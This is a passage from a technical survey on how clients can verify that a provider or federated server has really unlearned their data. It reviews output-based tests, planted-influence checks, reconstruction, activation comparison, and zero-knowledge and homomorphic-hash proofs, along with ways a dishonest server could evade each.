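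On retrained models, the F1 score ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 means perfect verdicts and about 0.5 means guessing. It depended mostly on group size and network type. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 removed, a ResNet-18 network gave 0.88 for groups of 400 records and 0.97 for groups of 2,000. A simpler network gave 0.61 and 0.82. A client in VeriFi's CIFAR-10 federation has 500 images, so it would be near the lower end of these group sizes.

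Zhang and colleagues designed the test for a small random part of the training data, but one client's records usually aren't a random sample. Because the pairing between the halves is arbitrary and shuffling destroys it, HSIC averaged over all shuffles depends only on how widely the outputs spread within each half. Training tends to push the classes apart, which would explain why groups from the training data score higher. But if a client has only one or two classes, its outputs spread less whatever the server does. Its data could therefore look untrained compared with reference groups drawn from the whole federation, even if the server had removed nothing.

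## Checks designed for a provider that may be dishonest

In all these tests, the suspected provider also builds the model that the client examines. A provider that wants to keep the data could therefore make the model pass the test without deleting the data. FedGCV, which Ma and colleagues trained against their own test's threshold, shows that passing the test doesn't guarantee deletion, even when there is no bad intent.

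### The same parameters from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even a client that receives the full model can't tell from its parameters whether the client's data was removed, because different datasets can produce the same parameters. Each training step moves the model by an average over a small batch of records, and different batches can have the same average.

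A model may not show whether the provider used a client's data, because different datasets can produce the same model. Suppose the model is just the average of its training data, {1, 3}, and the client that supplied the 3 asks for its removal. Retraining on the remaining 1 would change the model from 2 to 1. If the provider does nothing, the model stays at 2, but it would also be 2 if the provider had only ever trained on {2, 2}. The model therefore can't show that the provider never used the 3. A training log can't show this either, because a log that lists {2, 2} is as consistent with the model as one that lists {1, 3}.

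The argument assumes that the provider has other records that could have had the same effect as the deleted ones. Anyone who knew that only the 1 remained would reject a model of 2. The argument also assumes that training averages over batches and that the verifier tolerates a small error at each step. Some tolerance is unavoidable because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. Thudi and colleagues don't say how much a verifier should allow, but they report close enough matches for standard models and datasets.

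Thudi and colleagues conclude that closeness to a retrained model is the wrong definition of unlearning. This seems too strong for definitions based on probability, such as the one behind certified unlearning. Although {2, 2} could have produced a 2, honest retraining on the provider's remaining data may be very unlikely to do so. Thudi and colleagues answer that a provider could select its batches so that even the probabilities match. But the provider would then no longer be following the retraining procedure it had promised, and the client could discover this only by checking the procedure.

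So their practical conclusion holds either way. To show that it didn't use a record, a provider has to offer evidence about the algorithm it ran, such as a proof of execution, because a test of the finished model can only detect leftover influence or fail to detect any.

Such tests may also miss influence that remains. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, divided the existing verification strategies into two types and found that a dishonest provider could get around both while keeping the information it claimed to have unlearned. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, found the same for tests that rely on a model's outputs, which deceptive providers passed about 97 per cent of the time. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* warns that a model can pass one check and fail another, so some providers may not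 need to deceive a test, because they could publish only the results that suit them.

### Deleting some records and testing another

In a backdoor check or a membership test, the client usually tests the same records it asked the provider to delete, so the provider can tell from the request which of the model's answers the client will check. In *Really Unlearned?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) propose IndirectVerify, a check that uses different records for the request and the test.

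The client picks an ordinary image that the model should classify correctly, the reaction image, and a wrong label for it. It then makes small changes to some of its training images, without touching their labels, so that a model trained on them will give the reaction image the wrong label. For this to work, the changed images have to push the parameters in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled reaction image would. Let $\Phi$ be the gradient for the reaction image with the wrong label and $\Psi$ the average gradient for the changed images. The client adjusts the images to minimise

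$$1 - \frac{\langle \Phi, \Psi \rangle}{\|\Phi\|\,\|\Psi\|}$$

which is 0 when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

The client uploads the changed images with the rest of its data. After the provider trains the model, the client confirms that the model misclassifies the reaction image. It then asks the provider to delete the changed images and queries the reaction image again. If the model now classifies it correctly, the client concludes that the provider has deleted the changed images. The client only needs to query the model, but it has to know the model's architecture in advance.

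Xu and colleagues tested the check on five image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two types of network. For each reaction image, they changed 5 per cent of the training images, and they unlearned by retraining the models from scratch. The models misclassified every reaction image before unlearning and classified every one correctly afterwards. In a separate test, changing up to 4 per cent of the training images had almost no effect on the models' general accuracy.

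They also simulated a provider that altered the model's answers on the requested records without unlearning them. The model still misclassified the reaction image, so the client would have caught the deception.

However, each reaction image gives only one yes-or-no result. The paper reports no error rates and leaves a hypothesis test like Athena's to future work. As with a backdoor, the planted mistake might also fade with further training, and the client would then believe its data had been removed when it hadn't. The experiments don't test this possibility or any approximate unlearning method.

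The check is secure only if the provider can't identify the reaction image. Xu and colleagues argue that it can't, because each reaction image leads to a different set of changed images, while many sets of images correspond to no reaction image. This doesn't follow, because if different reaction images always lead to different sets, a given set can come from only one reaction image. Secrecy therefore depends on how much work it takes to find that image, which they don't estimate.

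### Measuring how much the model still has to learn

*TruVRF* doesn't require the client to plant anything. It uses the fact that a model's parameters change less when it trains on familiar records than on new ones. The tester trains a copy of the model briefly on a set of records and adds up the changes:

$$MS = \sum_i \left| \frac{\theta_i - \theta'_i}{\alpha} \right|$$

Here $\theta_i$ and $\theta'_i$ are a parameter's values before and after this extra training, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. TruVRF calls the total the model's sensitivity and uses it in three checks, each meant to catch a different kind of dishonest server.

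The class check is meant to catch a server that ignores the request. The tester measures how sensitive the old and new models are to each class of record. A model is more sensitive to a class when it has fewer training records from that class, so if the sensitivity has changed by less than about 1 per cent, the server probably did nothing.

The volume check is for a server that deletes only some of the records. The tester trains several shadow models on increasing numbers of records from the class, works out how much the sensitivity changes for each batch, and uses this to estimate how many records the server deleted.

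The sample check is meant to catch a server that deletes the right number of records from the right class, but not the ones the client named. The tester compares the new model's sensitivity to the named records with its sensitivity to an equal number of records it was never trained on. If the sensitivity to the named records is clearly lower, they are probably still in the training data.

The tester needs full copies of both models, the records in question and some unseen records. The paper gives this job to a company that collects people's data and sells them to the party that trains the model. The experiments weren't federated. With unlearning by retraining, the results were:

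| Dataset | Class check: accuracy | Volume check: average error | Sample check: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 4.8% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 93% | 6.0% | 92% |
| RAF-DB (facial expressions) | 89% | 8.2% | 91% |

For Fashion-MNIST, the paper reports an average error of 6.8 per cent, but the four results it lists average 6.0. When the server used SISA instead, the sample check's accuracy fell to 84 to 86 per cent. With an approximate method that gives the deleted records random labels, the volume check was off by 10 to 12 per cent.

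An accuracy of 90 per cent means one wrong verdict in ten, and the published figures don't separate false alarms from false acceptances. All twelve estimates of how many records were deleted were also too low, for example 470 when the server had deleted 500. An honest server would therefore appear to have kept between 2 and 10 per cent of the data, and a server that really kept that much would be hard to tell from an honest one.

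TruVRF distinguishes its sample check from membership inference, but both test whether certain records influence the model more than they should. TruVRF reports 92 per cent accuracy for the check. An existing membership attack reached 88 per cent on an overfitted model and 52 per cent, about the same as guessing, on one that wasn't overfitted. The comparison table doesn't show how overfitted the model was when TruVRF scored 92 per cent, so it is hard to judge how much more accurate the check is. The check was certainly faster, taking 52 seconds, while the attack took more than two hours, mostly to train shadow models.

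The three simulated servers cheated on how much data they deleted or which data they deleted, then handed over the model without further changes. None of them tried to influence the sensitivity itself.

### Recovering the records from the model

If a tester can reconstruct a training record from the model, the record has clearly left a trace there. Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, base a check called UnlearnGuard on this. It relies on a theoretical result about certain networks that have trained for long enough to separate two classes. Up to a change of scale, the parameters of such a network satisfy

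$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta M(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where $x_i$ is a training record, $y_i$ its label (1 or −1) and $M$ the network's output. The weight $\lambda_i$ is zero for all records except those nearest the boundary between the classes. The parameters are therefore a weighted sum of contributions from these borderline records, and a computer can search for a set of images and weights that adds up to them. UnlearnGuard follows this with a second search that makes the network more confident about the recovered images, which brings more of them close to real training records.

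The client sends the record to a trusted third party, which gets the full model from the provider and runs the search. The third party compares every recovered image with the record, using a similarity score (SSIM) that is 1 for identical images. If any image is similar enough, the record counts as present. After the provider says it has unlearned the record, the third party repeats the search on the new model. The client accepts the deletion if the record was present the first time and absent the second.

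The paper describes the first search as optional, but as with a trigger, absence afterwards proves little without it.

The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with retraining as the unlearning method. The similarity scores of the deleted records dropped sharply, while those of the remaining records stayed high. In one MNIST test, about 255 training images had a recovered counterpart with a similarity above 0.15. The paper claims that this allows over 40 times as many checks as a backdoor method, but its own figure for that method is ten checks, which makes the ratio about 25.

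A similarity threshold of 0.15 is also low. At that level, the recovered images only partly show the original, and one person's handwritten seven can look much like another's. To judge this threshold, one would need to know how often a record the model never trained on also has a match above 0.15, but the paper reports similarity scores rather than error rates.

UnlearnGuard tests its method against later changes to the model by a dishonest or careless provider. In two tests, the provider deleted none of the data, but either removed a random 20 per cent of the parameters in each layer or trained the model further on unmarked data. These changes disabled a backdoor, so a client that relied on it would have wrongly accepted the deletion, but UnlearnGuard could still recover the records. In a third test, the provider unlearned the data properly and then trained on them again, and UnlearnGuard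 again recovered them. This is useful against a server that trains on the data again after the first check, provided that someone repeats the check.

The paper also tested the method that gives deleted records random labels. After this "unlearning", more of the recovered images closely resembled training images than before, perhaps because the method trains the model on the same images again. None of the tests involved a provider that tried to make records harder to recover.

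### Comparing the inside of the old and new models

Zhou and colleagues respond to the weakness of output-based tests by looking at activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. Their check, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), works as follows:

1. The verifier runs the old and new models on the records to be forgotten, on an equal number of records that stay in the training data, and on a set of reference records.
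2. For each record, it calculates four scores for how the activations differ between the two models. The scores measure changes in which units are active, in the overall direction of the activations, in which reference records are most similar, and in how well the record fits in with others of its class.
3. For each score, it subtracts the average for the retained records from the average for the forgotten ones. This cancels out changes that affect the whole model.
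4. It shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to find out how large a gap arises by chance.
5. It accepts the unlearning if the second largest of the four gaps, measured in standard deviations, is above a cutoff taken from the shuffled results.

Suppose the gaps are 4.1, 3.2, 0.8 and −0.3 standard deviations and the cutoff is 1.9. The verifier accepts the claim because the second-largest gap, 3.2, is above the cutoff. If that gap were 1.2, the verifier would reject the claim despite the 4.1, because at least two gaps must exceed the cutoff.

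The verifier needs software that runs both models and shows their activations, but it doesn't need the parameters. Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs, using retraining, SISA and four approximate unlearning methods. RUV's verdicts were right 98.9 per cent of the time for requests to remove a whole class or person, and 94.9 per cent of the time for requests to remove individual records (10 per cent of the records in the main tests). For the same two kinds of request, it rejected 99.5 and 99.8 per cent of the deceptive submissions that output-based tests usually accepted.

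Those submissions were designed to get past output-based tests, so the rejection rates don't measure how well RUV would do against a provider that prepares for it. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a provider would have a much harder task, because it would have to change several properties of the activations for only the requested records and keep the model accurate, without knowing the retained records or the cutoff. Their argument is plausible, but it concerns how hard the deception would be and doesn't rule it out.

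A pass is also weaker evidence of complete removal than it may seem. One of the approximate methods was SSD. In the study by Yong and colleagues, a model's internal representation of a forgotten class was almost as far from a retrained model's after SSD as before it. If RUV accepted the SSD models, as its high average accuracy suggests, then it accepts changes that fall well short of retraining. RUV detects that the provider acted on the requested records in particular, but the size of the gap doesn't show how much of their influence remains.

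RUV rejects the provider's claim when it detects no difference, whereas a membership test would pass the provider. This protects the client against a provider that does nothing, but it can also lead RUV to reject an honest provider's claim. If other people's records closely resemble the deleted ones, even full retraining may change the deleted records' activations no more than those of the retained records.

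### Which checks a departing client could use

Some of this is easier in a federation. A client receives the full model while it is a member, so it can calculate gradients, run the UnlearnGuard search and read activations without anyone's permission. It also keeps its records to itself, and when it leaves, it can ask the server to remove its whole contribution without naming any of them. A server without the records can't easily adjust the model's answers on them, so much of what IndirectVerify protects against is less of a threat.

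IndirectVerify also needs more data than most clients have. A client in VeriFi's federation holds 1 per cent of the training data, so it couldn't reach the 5 per cent used in the experiments even by changing every record. Averaging with other clients' updates would weaken the effect further. A client that held a tenth of the data would have a better chance. It could also keep running the test after leaving if the model is publicly available, because the test only needs the model's answers.

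TruVRF's class and volume checks have a similar problem. When the server unlearned by retraining, the smallest deletion in the volume experiments was 500 records from one class, and the errors grew as the deletions got smaller. The tests with SISA used deletions of up to 400 records, but the paper reports only one average error per dataset, between 6 and 10 per cent. By comparison, a client in VeriFi's CIFAR-10 federation has about 50 images per class. Both checks also measure how much data of a class went into the model, regardless of which client supplied it. If another hospital leaves the consortium in the same month, the model becomes more sensitive to the classes the two hospitals share, and the first hospital could mistake this for the removal of its own data.

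TruVRF's sample check fits a federation best because the client already has the new model and its own records. If the client withheld some records at random before training, it also has the unseen records for comparison. It could then replace TruVRF's fixed threshold with the shuffling test described for control records, which limits false alarms whatever data the other clients hold. Nobody seems to have tried this combination in a federation. It would share the main limit of control records, which is that they can't detect general patterns the model learned from the client's data.

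UnlearnGuard would need no third party, but its search recovers other clients' training records along with the client's own, so any client could use a working check to spy on the rest. If the federation prevents this, for example by adding noise during training, the check will probably stop working too.

RUV, like SMI, needs records that are still in the training data, which only the remaining clients have. The departing client could ask one of them to run the check, but it would have to hand over its own records. It might instead use the records it withheld from training as the comparison group. The change in the model's behavior on those records should indicate how much the model changed in general, and the change on the formerly trained records should be larger. Zhou and colleagues evaluated a different test, so their accuracy figures wouldn't apply to this one.

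All four checks also assume that the client is testing the model actually in use. A server could send the departing client a model without that client's data and send everyone else a model that still contains it. The client's test would pass, and the result would be correct for the model it examined. Zhou and colleagues explicitly do not address whether the audited model is the one in use. Sommer and colleagues suggested anonymous queries to address this, but a federated server knows which client it is sending a model to.

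Clients can check whether the server sent them the same model by comparing hashes, short codes that almost certainly change if any parameter does. Each client calculates the hash of the model it received, and they exchange hashes without going through the server. If the departing client's hash matches a remaining client's, both have the same model. This requires at least one remaining client that doesn't collude with the server, and it doesn't work if the server has a legitimate reason to send clients different versions. A match is valid only for that round, because further training changes the model.

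## Cryptographic proof that unlearning was carried out

Matching hashes can show that two clients received the same model, but not how the server made it. The parameters can't show this either, because different datasets can produce the same parameters. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2025) therefore require a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed procedure on a dataset without the deleted record, rather than a test of whether the model still retains information about it. Such a proof establishes correctness rather than completeness. Their scheme, first described in a 2022 preprint, is for a single company that holds all its users' records.

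The provider has to prove how it trained the model from the first round on, as well as proving the unlearning step. Suppose it promises to unlearn a record by subtracting the updates it stored for that record. If it stored zeros, it can truthfully prove that it subtracted what it had stored, even though the model hasn't changed. The provider also has to keep proving every later round, because otherwise it could delete a record in one round and add it again in the next.

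### Two lists and a chain of proofs

The scheme relies on hashes and on a kind of proof called a SNARK. A provider that publishes a hash of its training set has committed to that set, since nobody can feasibly find a second set with the same hash. Users learn almost nothing about a record from its hash, as long as the records are too varied to guess. (Anyone who suspects that a record is one of ten possibilities can hash all ten and compare.)

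A SNARK proves that a program produced a given output from inputs that may stay private. The provider translates the program into a long list of equations, called constraints, that contain only additions and multiplications. It then proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. An honest provider can always get its proof accepted, and the chance of getting a false statement accepted is negligible. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the people who check it learn nothing about the private inputs beyond what the statement itself implies.

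Before training, the provider and its users agree on three functions. $f_I$ sets up the model, $f_T$ trains it on new records, and $f_U$ removes records, for example by retraining. The provider keeps two lists of hashes, $D$ for records in the training set and $U$ for deleted ones. Each entry stands for a pair $(u,d)$, a user and one of that user's records. Then it works in rounds:

1. Users send records to add, or name records to delete.
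2. In a training round, the provider runs $f_T$ on the new records. It publishes a commitment to the model, the stored training state and both lists. It proves that it ran $f_T$, that none of the new records is on $U$, and that $U$ hasn't changed.
3. In an unlearning round, the provider runs $f_U$, moves the deleted records' hashes from $D$ to $U$ and publishes a new commitment. It proves that it ran $f_U$ and that all earlier entries are still on $U$.
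4. After an unlearning round, it sends each user who asked for a deletion a proof that their record is absent from the training set.

The provider proves that a record is absent from $D$ by showing that it is on $U$, since the other proofs rule out any overlap between the two lists. The commitment to $U$ is the last link in a hash chain, in which each link is the hash of the previous link and the next entry. The provider sends the user what they need to recalculate the chain from their own record to the end. If the result matches the commitment, the record is on $U$.

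For an example with four records, suppose the agreed training procedure simply takes their average:

| Round | What the provider does | Training list | Deleted list | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds four users' records | (P, 2), (Q, 4), (R, 6), (S, 20) | empty | 8 |
| 2 | Deletes S's record and retrains | (P, 2), (Q, 4), (R, 6) | (S, 20) | 4 |
| 3, first attempt | Tries to add (S, 20) again | unchanged | (S, 20) | no valid proof |
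| 3, second attempt | Adds (T, 20) | (P, 2), (Q, 4), (R, 6), (T, 20) | (S, 20) | 8 |

In the second attempt, the provider adds the same value under the name of an invented user, T, and the proof goes through.

Eisenhofer and colleagues define security as a game that a cheating provider $\mathcal{A}$ tries to win. Let $D_i$ be the training set behind the commitment of round $i$. The provider wins if all its proofs pass and, for some record and some rounds $k < \ell$,

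$$(u,d) \in D_{k-1}\setminus D_k \quad\text{and}\quad (u,d) \in D_\ell$$

In words, the provider proved that it deleted the record in round $k$, but the record is back in round $\ell$. The scheme is secure if every provider with realistic computing power has

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}\ \text{wins}] \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the cryptography and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $\lambda$. Since users see only hashes, the definition also has to pin down which datasets lie behind them. It does this with an "extractor", an algorithm that gets the same inputs and random choices as the provider and outputs the sets $D_0, \dots, D_\ell$. If an extractor exists, the provider must have known actual datasets that fit its commitments.

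In the example, the provider would win with the record (S, 20), $k=2$ and $\ell=3$. But (S, 20) went onto the deleted list in round 2, and that list can only grow. The proof for round 3 shows that the lists don't overlap. To win, the provider would therefore have to find two inputs with the same hash or get a false proof accepted.

The definition covers the lists but not the model's behaviour, so the security theorem holds for any $f_U$, even one that moves S's hash to the deleted list and leaves the model at 8. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave the parties to agree on a meaningful function, much as a browser and a website must agree on a secure cipher before exchanging data.

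### What the proofs cost

The main timings are for a linear regression that Eisenhofer and colleagues trained on 100 artificial records with 10 features each, in three passes. They then deleted 10 records. On a server with two processors and 256 GB of memory, the proof of training took about four and a half minutes and checking it took a little over a minute and a half. The proof of absence took less than a second. The proof of unlearning depended on the method:

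| Unlearning method | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Subtracting stored updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Training in reverse on the deleted records | 53 s | 20 s |

The cheaper proofs are for the two approximate procedures.

Computation time rises quickly with model size. For a neural network with four hidden neurons, generating the proof of training took 24 minutes and checking it took almost 7. Another version of the proof system cuts checking to under a second, but proving the linear regression then takes about 34 minutes, and each user needs a one-time, 8-minute setup.

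Checking has to continue after a user's record is deleted, because the provider could add it again later. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a departing user can rely on an honest majority of the other users, or on an auditor, to keep checking. Everyone then has to see the same commitments, because a provider that showed one series to the departing user and another to everyone else could pass both sets of checks. If a medical study collects its data once and the participants trust the original training, the provider can skip the proof of training and prove only the deletions.

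### zkUnlearner's bit masks

In this scheme, a deletion changes the inputs of the computation, so the provider may have to rebuild the constraints. Building them took from 17 seconds to almost 49 minutes in the experiments. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the dataset and the constraints fixed and excludes deleted records with a mask, a row of bits with 1 for each record that stays and 0 for each deleted one. After a deletion request, the provider retrains from scratch with the mask and proves every step of gradient descent.

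For a linear regression, let $x_{ij}$ be feature $j$ of record $i$, $y_i$ the true value, $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction and $b_i$ the record's bit. Up to a constant factor, the gradient for weight $j$ is

$$g_j = \frac{1}{\hat N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,x_{ij}\,(\hat y_i - y_i), \qquad \hat N = \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i$$

In the four-record example, a model at 8 has errors of 6, 4, 2 and −12. With the mask 1111, the errors cancel out, so the model stays at 8. With 1110, the remaining three errors average 4, so the model moves down until it reaches 4, the average of the three remaining records.

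The provider publishes a commitment to the mask, and the owner of the data checks and signs it. Other users can't see how many bits are 0, whereas the earlier scheme's list of deleted records reveals how many were deleted. Each new mask is the bitwise AND of the old mask and the requested one, so the provider can't restore a deleted record. For example, if the provider requests 1111 after 1110, the result is still 1110.

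The same method also works for features and classes. A mask with one bit for every feature of every record could let a user blank out the faces in their photographs and leave the rest in the training data. For classes, the mask flips bits in the labels, so that [1, 0, 0] for "dog" might become [0, 1, 0] for "fox". This corrects the label without removing the record, and a later mask can undo it.

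### Tying the proof to real deletion

A proof of gradient descent shows that each step used permitted records, but not why the provider chose them. If one of 256 records is deleted and each batch holds ten, the provider has about $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ batches to choose from. As in the argument from parameters, a provider that secretly kept the deleted record can look for batches that move the model almost exactly as a batch containing that record would. If it trains on those batches, every step in the proof is correct, but the deleted record still influences the model.

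Wang and colleagues use a verifiable random function to stop the provider from choosing which records go into each batch. The provider feeds an input and its secret key into the function and gets a random-looking number and a proof that it calculated the number properly. The numbers determine the batches. The provider is left with 26 batches in each pass through the data, so it has far less chance of finding one that imitates the deleted record. The paper doesn't estimate that chance.

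The protection also depends on who picks the input. A provider that can choose it freely could try thousands of inputs and keep the most favourable one, and the paper doesn't specify how to prevent this. The earlier scheme may have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues write that it works only when each step uses the whole dataset, but its experiments used one record per step, with the random choices fixed by a seed at set-up. If the provider runs the set-up, it can try different seeds.

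Random batches don't help against a near-copy of the deleted record, because a full pass uses every record anyway. zkUnlearner therefore makes the provider prove, for each record $m$ in a batch, whether its gradient is within a distance $\xi$ of the deleted record's gradient:

$$\|g_m - g_u\| \le \xi$$

The check would flag T's 20 in the example, but T might be a real person whose value happens to be 20, in which case a model retrained without S should still use it. Wang and colleagues consider deleting flagged records too, but leave the question open because this could infringe the rights of the people who supplied them and could let a malicious user get other people's data removed.

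The measurements covered a single training step on an ordinary desktop processor. The masks added only 1.6 per cent to the number of constraints for a linear regression and 0.17 per cent for a small neural network. The table compares the largest network in each study.

| | Eisenhofer and colleagues | zkUnlearner |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 10 inputs, 4 hidden neurons | 4 inputs, 4 hidden neurons, 4 outputs |
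| Training covered by the proof | 3 passes over 100 records | 1 step on 50 records |
| Time to prove | 24 min 16 s | 0.94 s |
| Time to check | 6 min 42 s | 0.2 s |
| Size of proof | not reported | 192 bytes |

Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so three passes over 100 records in batches of 50 would take zkUnlearner about six seconds, plus about four for the check on near-copies. Part of the difference comes from the proof system. zkUnlearner uses Groth16, which has small proofs that are quick to check but needs a trusted set-up, which took 8.9 seconds for this one step. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers used in the set-up can forge proofs, so whoever runs it has to destroy them, and the provider shouldn't be the one to run it.

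### The distance to models in use

Both networks have around 50 parameters. VeriFi's CIFAR-10 model is 44 megabytes, or about 11 million parameters if each takes up four bytes, and it is small by current standards.

Proofs of ordinary training, without unlearning, have come closer to that size. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) proved training steps for a simplified VGG-11 image classifier with 10 million parameters. Each step takes about 15 minutes to prove, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). With batches of 16, one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 3,125 steps and would take more than a month to prove, and training usually needs many passes.

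*zkDL* (2023) reports a much shorter time of less than a second per step for an eight-layer network of the same size, using batches of 64 and a program written for graphics processors. At that rate, one pass would take at most 13 minutes. The gap probably comes from differences in networks, hardware and proof systems, but confirming this would require a direct comparison.

Proofs of training are more manageable for simple models, even with a lot of data. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) studied logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that their method needs 72 seconds and a 350 MB proof for one pass over 262,144 records with 1,024 features. A hospital consortium with this kind of model might find that acceptable.

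Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove a large language model's whole training run with current techniques, so they instead prove how the finished model performs on a given text. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The provider has to commit to the model before the auditor chooses the text, so it can't adjust the model to suit the test. One test they allow for measures the model's loss on a single record. This again tests whether the model remembers the record, so it has all the weaknesses of a membership test, except that the provider can't swap models halfway through.

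### What a valid proof leaves open

Eisenhofer and colleagues' proofs do not show that the user T exists. The provider could even keep S's name and change the value from 20 to 20.001, which gives a new hash. zkUnlearner's fixed dataset makes it harder to add a copy after the request, but a copy present from the start remains unless the gradient check flags it and somebody acts on the warning.

The provider may also keep the model from round 1, with its value of 8, and use it to answer queries. Eisenhofer and colleagues point to verifiable inference as a remedy, in which each answer comes with a proof that the committed model produced it. These proofs cover only the service that provides them. A provider that has kept S's record can still secretly train a different model on it. Proving that the provider has erased every copy of the record is a separate problem, which Eisenhofer and colleagues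 call non-trivial.

Even when the unlearning procedure runs exactly as agreed, it can remove too little. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) made it practical to prove approximate unlearning for a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier. The roles are reversed in this setting. A company sends a model to people's devices, which adapt it to their owners, and each device later has to prove to the company that it removed certain data. The device zeroes the weights on a list supplied by the company, then adjusts other weights to repair the damage. This takes a single calculation instead of thousands of training steps, and the proof took about two hours and 400 MB.

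Maheri and colleagues define unlearning as successful if the resulting model behaves almost like one retrained without the data. But neither party can build the retrained model in practice, and the proof doesn't involve it. If the company's list misses half of the weights that matter, a device that follows it still gets a valid proof. They had to measure separately how much the method forgets.

Certified unlearning would close this gap. It suits linear models best, and proofs of execution also take the least computation for those models, so it is a little surprising that none of these papers combines certified unlearning with a proof of execution.

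### Why a federated server can't adopt the scheme

In both schemes, the provider feeds the training records into the proof as private inputs. A federated server doesn't have those records, so it can't hash the training set or prove that a client calculated a gradient from particular data.

The server could instead commit to the updates it received, then prove that it removed the departing client's updates and combined the rest according to the formula. But some of that client's influence would remain in the other clients' updates, as in the three-client example.

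To retrain, the server needs new updates from the remaining clients. It also needs evidence that they used the data they had committed to, which only they can supply. Wang and colleagues note in a short paragraph on federations that the data providers must then produce the proof instead of the model's trainer, but they don't test this. The remaining hospitals would have to commit to their records before any hospital leaves, then prove each of their training steps on their own machines for the benefit of the hospital that left.

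## Proofs exchanged between clients and server

Proving every client's training takes a lot of computation, so some schemes cover only what the server does with the updates it receives. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such scheme, VerFU, designed for federations in which drones act as servers for the vehicles, cameras and phones below them. A client that moves out of range or wants to leave can ask the server to subtract everything the client has contributed, then check the subtraction without seeing anyone else's updates.

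### A hash that can add and subtract

With an ordinary hash, the hashes of two numbers give no clue to the hash of their sum. VerFU uses a linear homomorphic hash, for which multiplying two hashes gives the hash of the sum. A small example is

$$h(x) = 2^x \bmod 11$$

where "mod 11" means the remainder after dividing by 11. Here $h(3) = 8$ and $h(4) = 5$. Their product is 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and $h(7)$ is also 7. Division works too. Dividing by 5 means multiplying by 9, because 5 × 9 leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 7 by $h(4)$ therefore gives 63, which leaves 8, and that is $h(3)$ again.

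This hash is far too small to be secure. Anyone can work out $x$ by trying a few values, and numbers that are ten apart have the same hash. Real schemes use very large groups (sets of numbers with this kind of multiplication), in which it isn't feasible to recover $x$ or to find two inputs with the same hash. To hash an update $v$ with many parameters, VerFU uses a separate base $g_k$ for each parameter and multiplies the results:

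$$h(v) = \prod_k g_k^{\,v_k}$$

### The departing client's last round

A client that wants to leave has to take part in one more round:

1. Each remaining client hashes its update for the round. The departing client instead hashes its historical contribution, the sum of all the updates it has sent.
2. Each client sends the server a commitment to its hash, and the server forwards all the commitments to everyone.
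3. Each client encrypts its update or total and sends it with a flag, +1 for a remaining client and −1 for a departing one.
4. The server adds the encrypted updates and subtracts the encrypted totals. The encryption system, Paillier, allows this without decryption. The server sends everyone the encrypted result.
5. The clients decrypt the result and use it to update the model.
6. The clients open their commitments by revealing the hashes and the random strings they used. The server forwards these to the departing client, which checks them against the commitments.
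7. The departing client multiplies the remaining clients' hashes, divides by the hashes of the departing clients' totals, and compares this with the hash of the decrypted result.

Without the commitments, a server could wait until it had seen all the hashes and then forward altered ones that matched a false result.

With $v_i$ for a remaining client's update, $c_j$ for a departing client's total and $|U|$ for the number of clients in the round, the new model and the final check are

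$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{a}{|U|}, \qquad a = \sum_i v_i - \sum_j c_j, \qquad h(a) \overset{?}{=} \frac{\prod_i h(v_i)}{\prod_j h(c_j)}$$

In the three-client example, the model was at 6 after two rounds. A client's update in VerFU is the change it proposes to the model, so C's were 9 and 7, a total of 16. In the third round, A and B started from 6 and proposed changes of −2 and −1.

| | Value | Hash |
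|---|---|---|
| A's update | −2 | 3 |
| B's update | −1 | 6 |
| C's total | 16 | 9 |
| Result after subtracting C's total | −19 | 2 |
| Result if the server subtracts nothing | −3 | 7 |

C calculates 3 × 6 / 9 = 2, which matches the hash of −19 but not the hash of −3. In this tiny group, C would also accept −9, the result of subtracting 6 instead of 16, because −9 and −19 have the same hash.

### What Xu and colleagues prove

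The security theorem applies when the clients are honest and the server runs ordinary training properly but may skip a removal or carry out only part of it. The chance that a departing client accepts a wrong result from this server is negligible if the commitment scheme is secure and nobody can feasibly recover $x$ from $h(x)$.

However, a dishonest server might cheat one round after the removal. It still has C's encrypted total and could add it to the next round's result, restoring exactly what it had subtracted. Only departing clients run the final check, so nobody will notice if no client is leaving that round. The server could also send C the correct result and everyone else a different one. The remaining clients could catch both tricks by running the check themselves every round, which would take them extra time.

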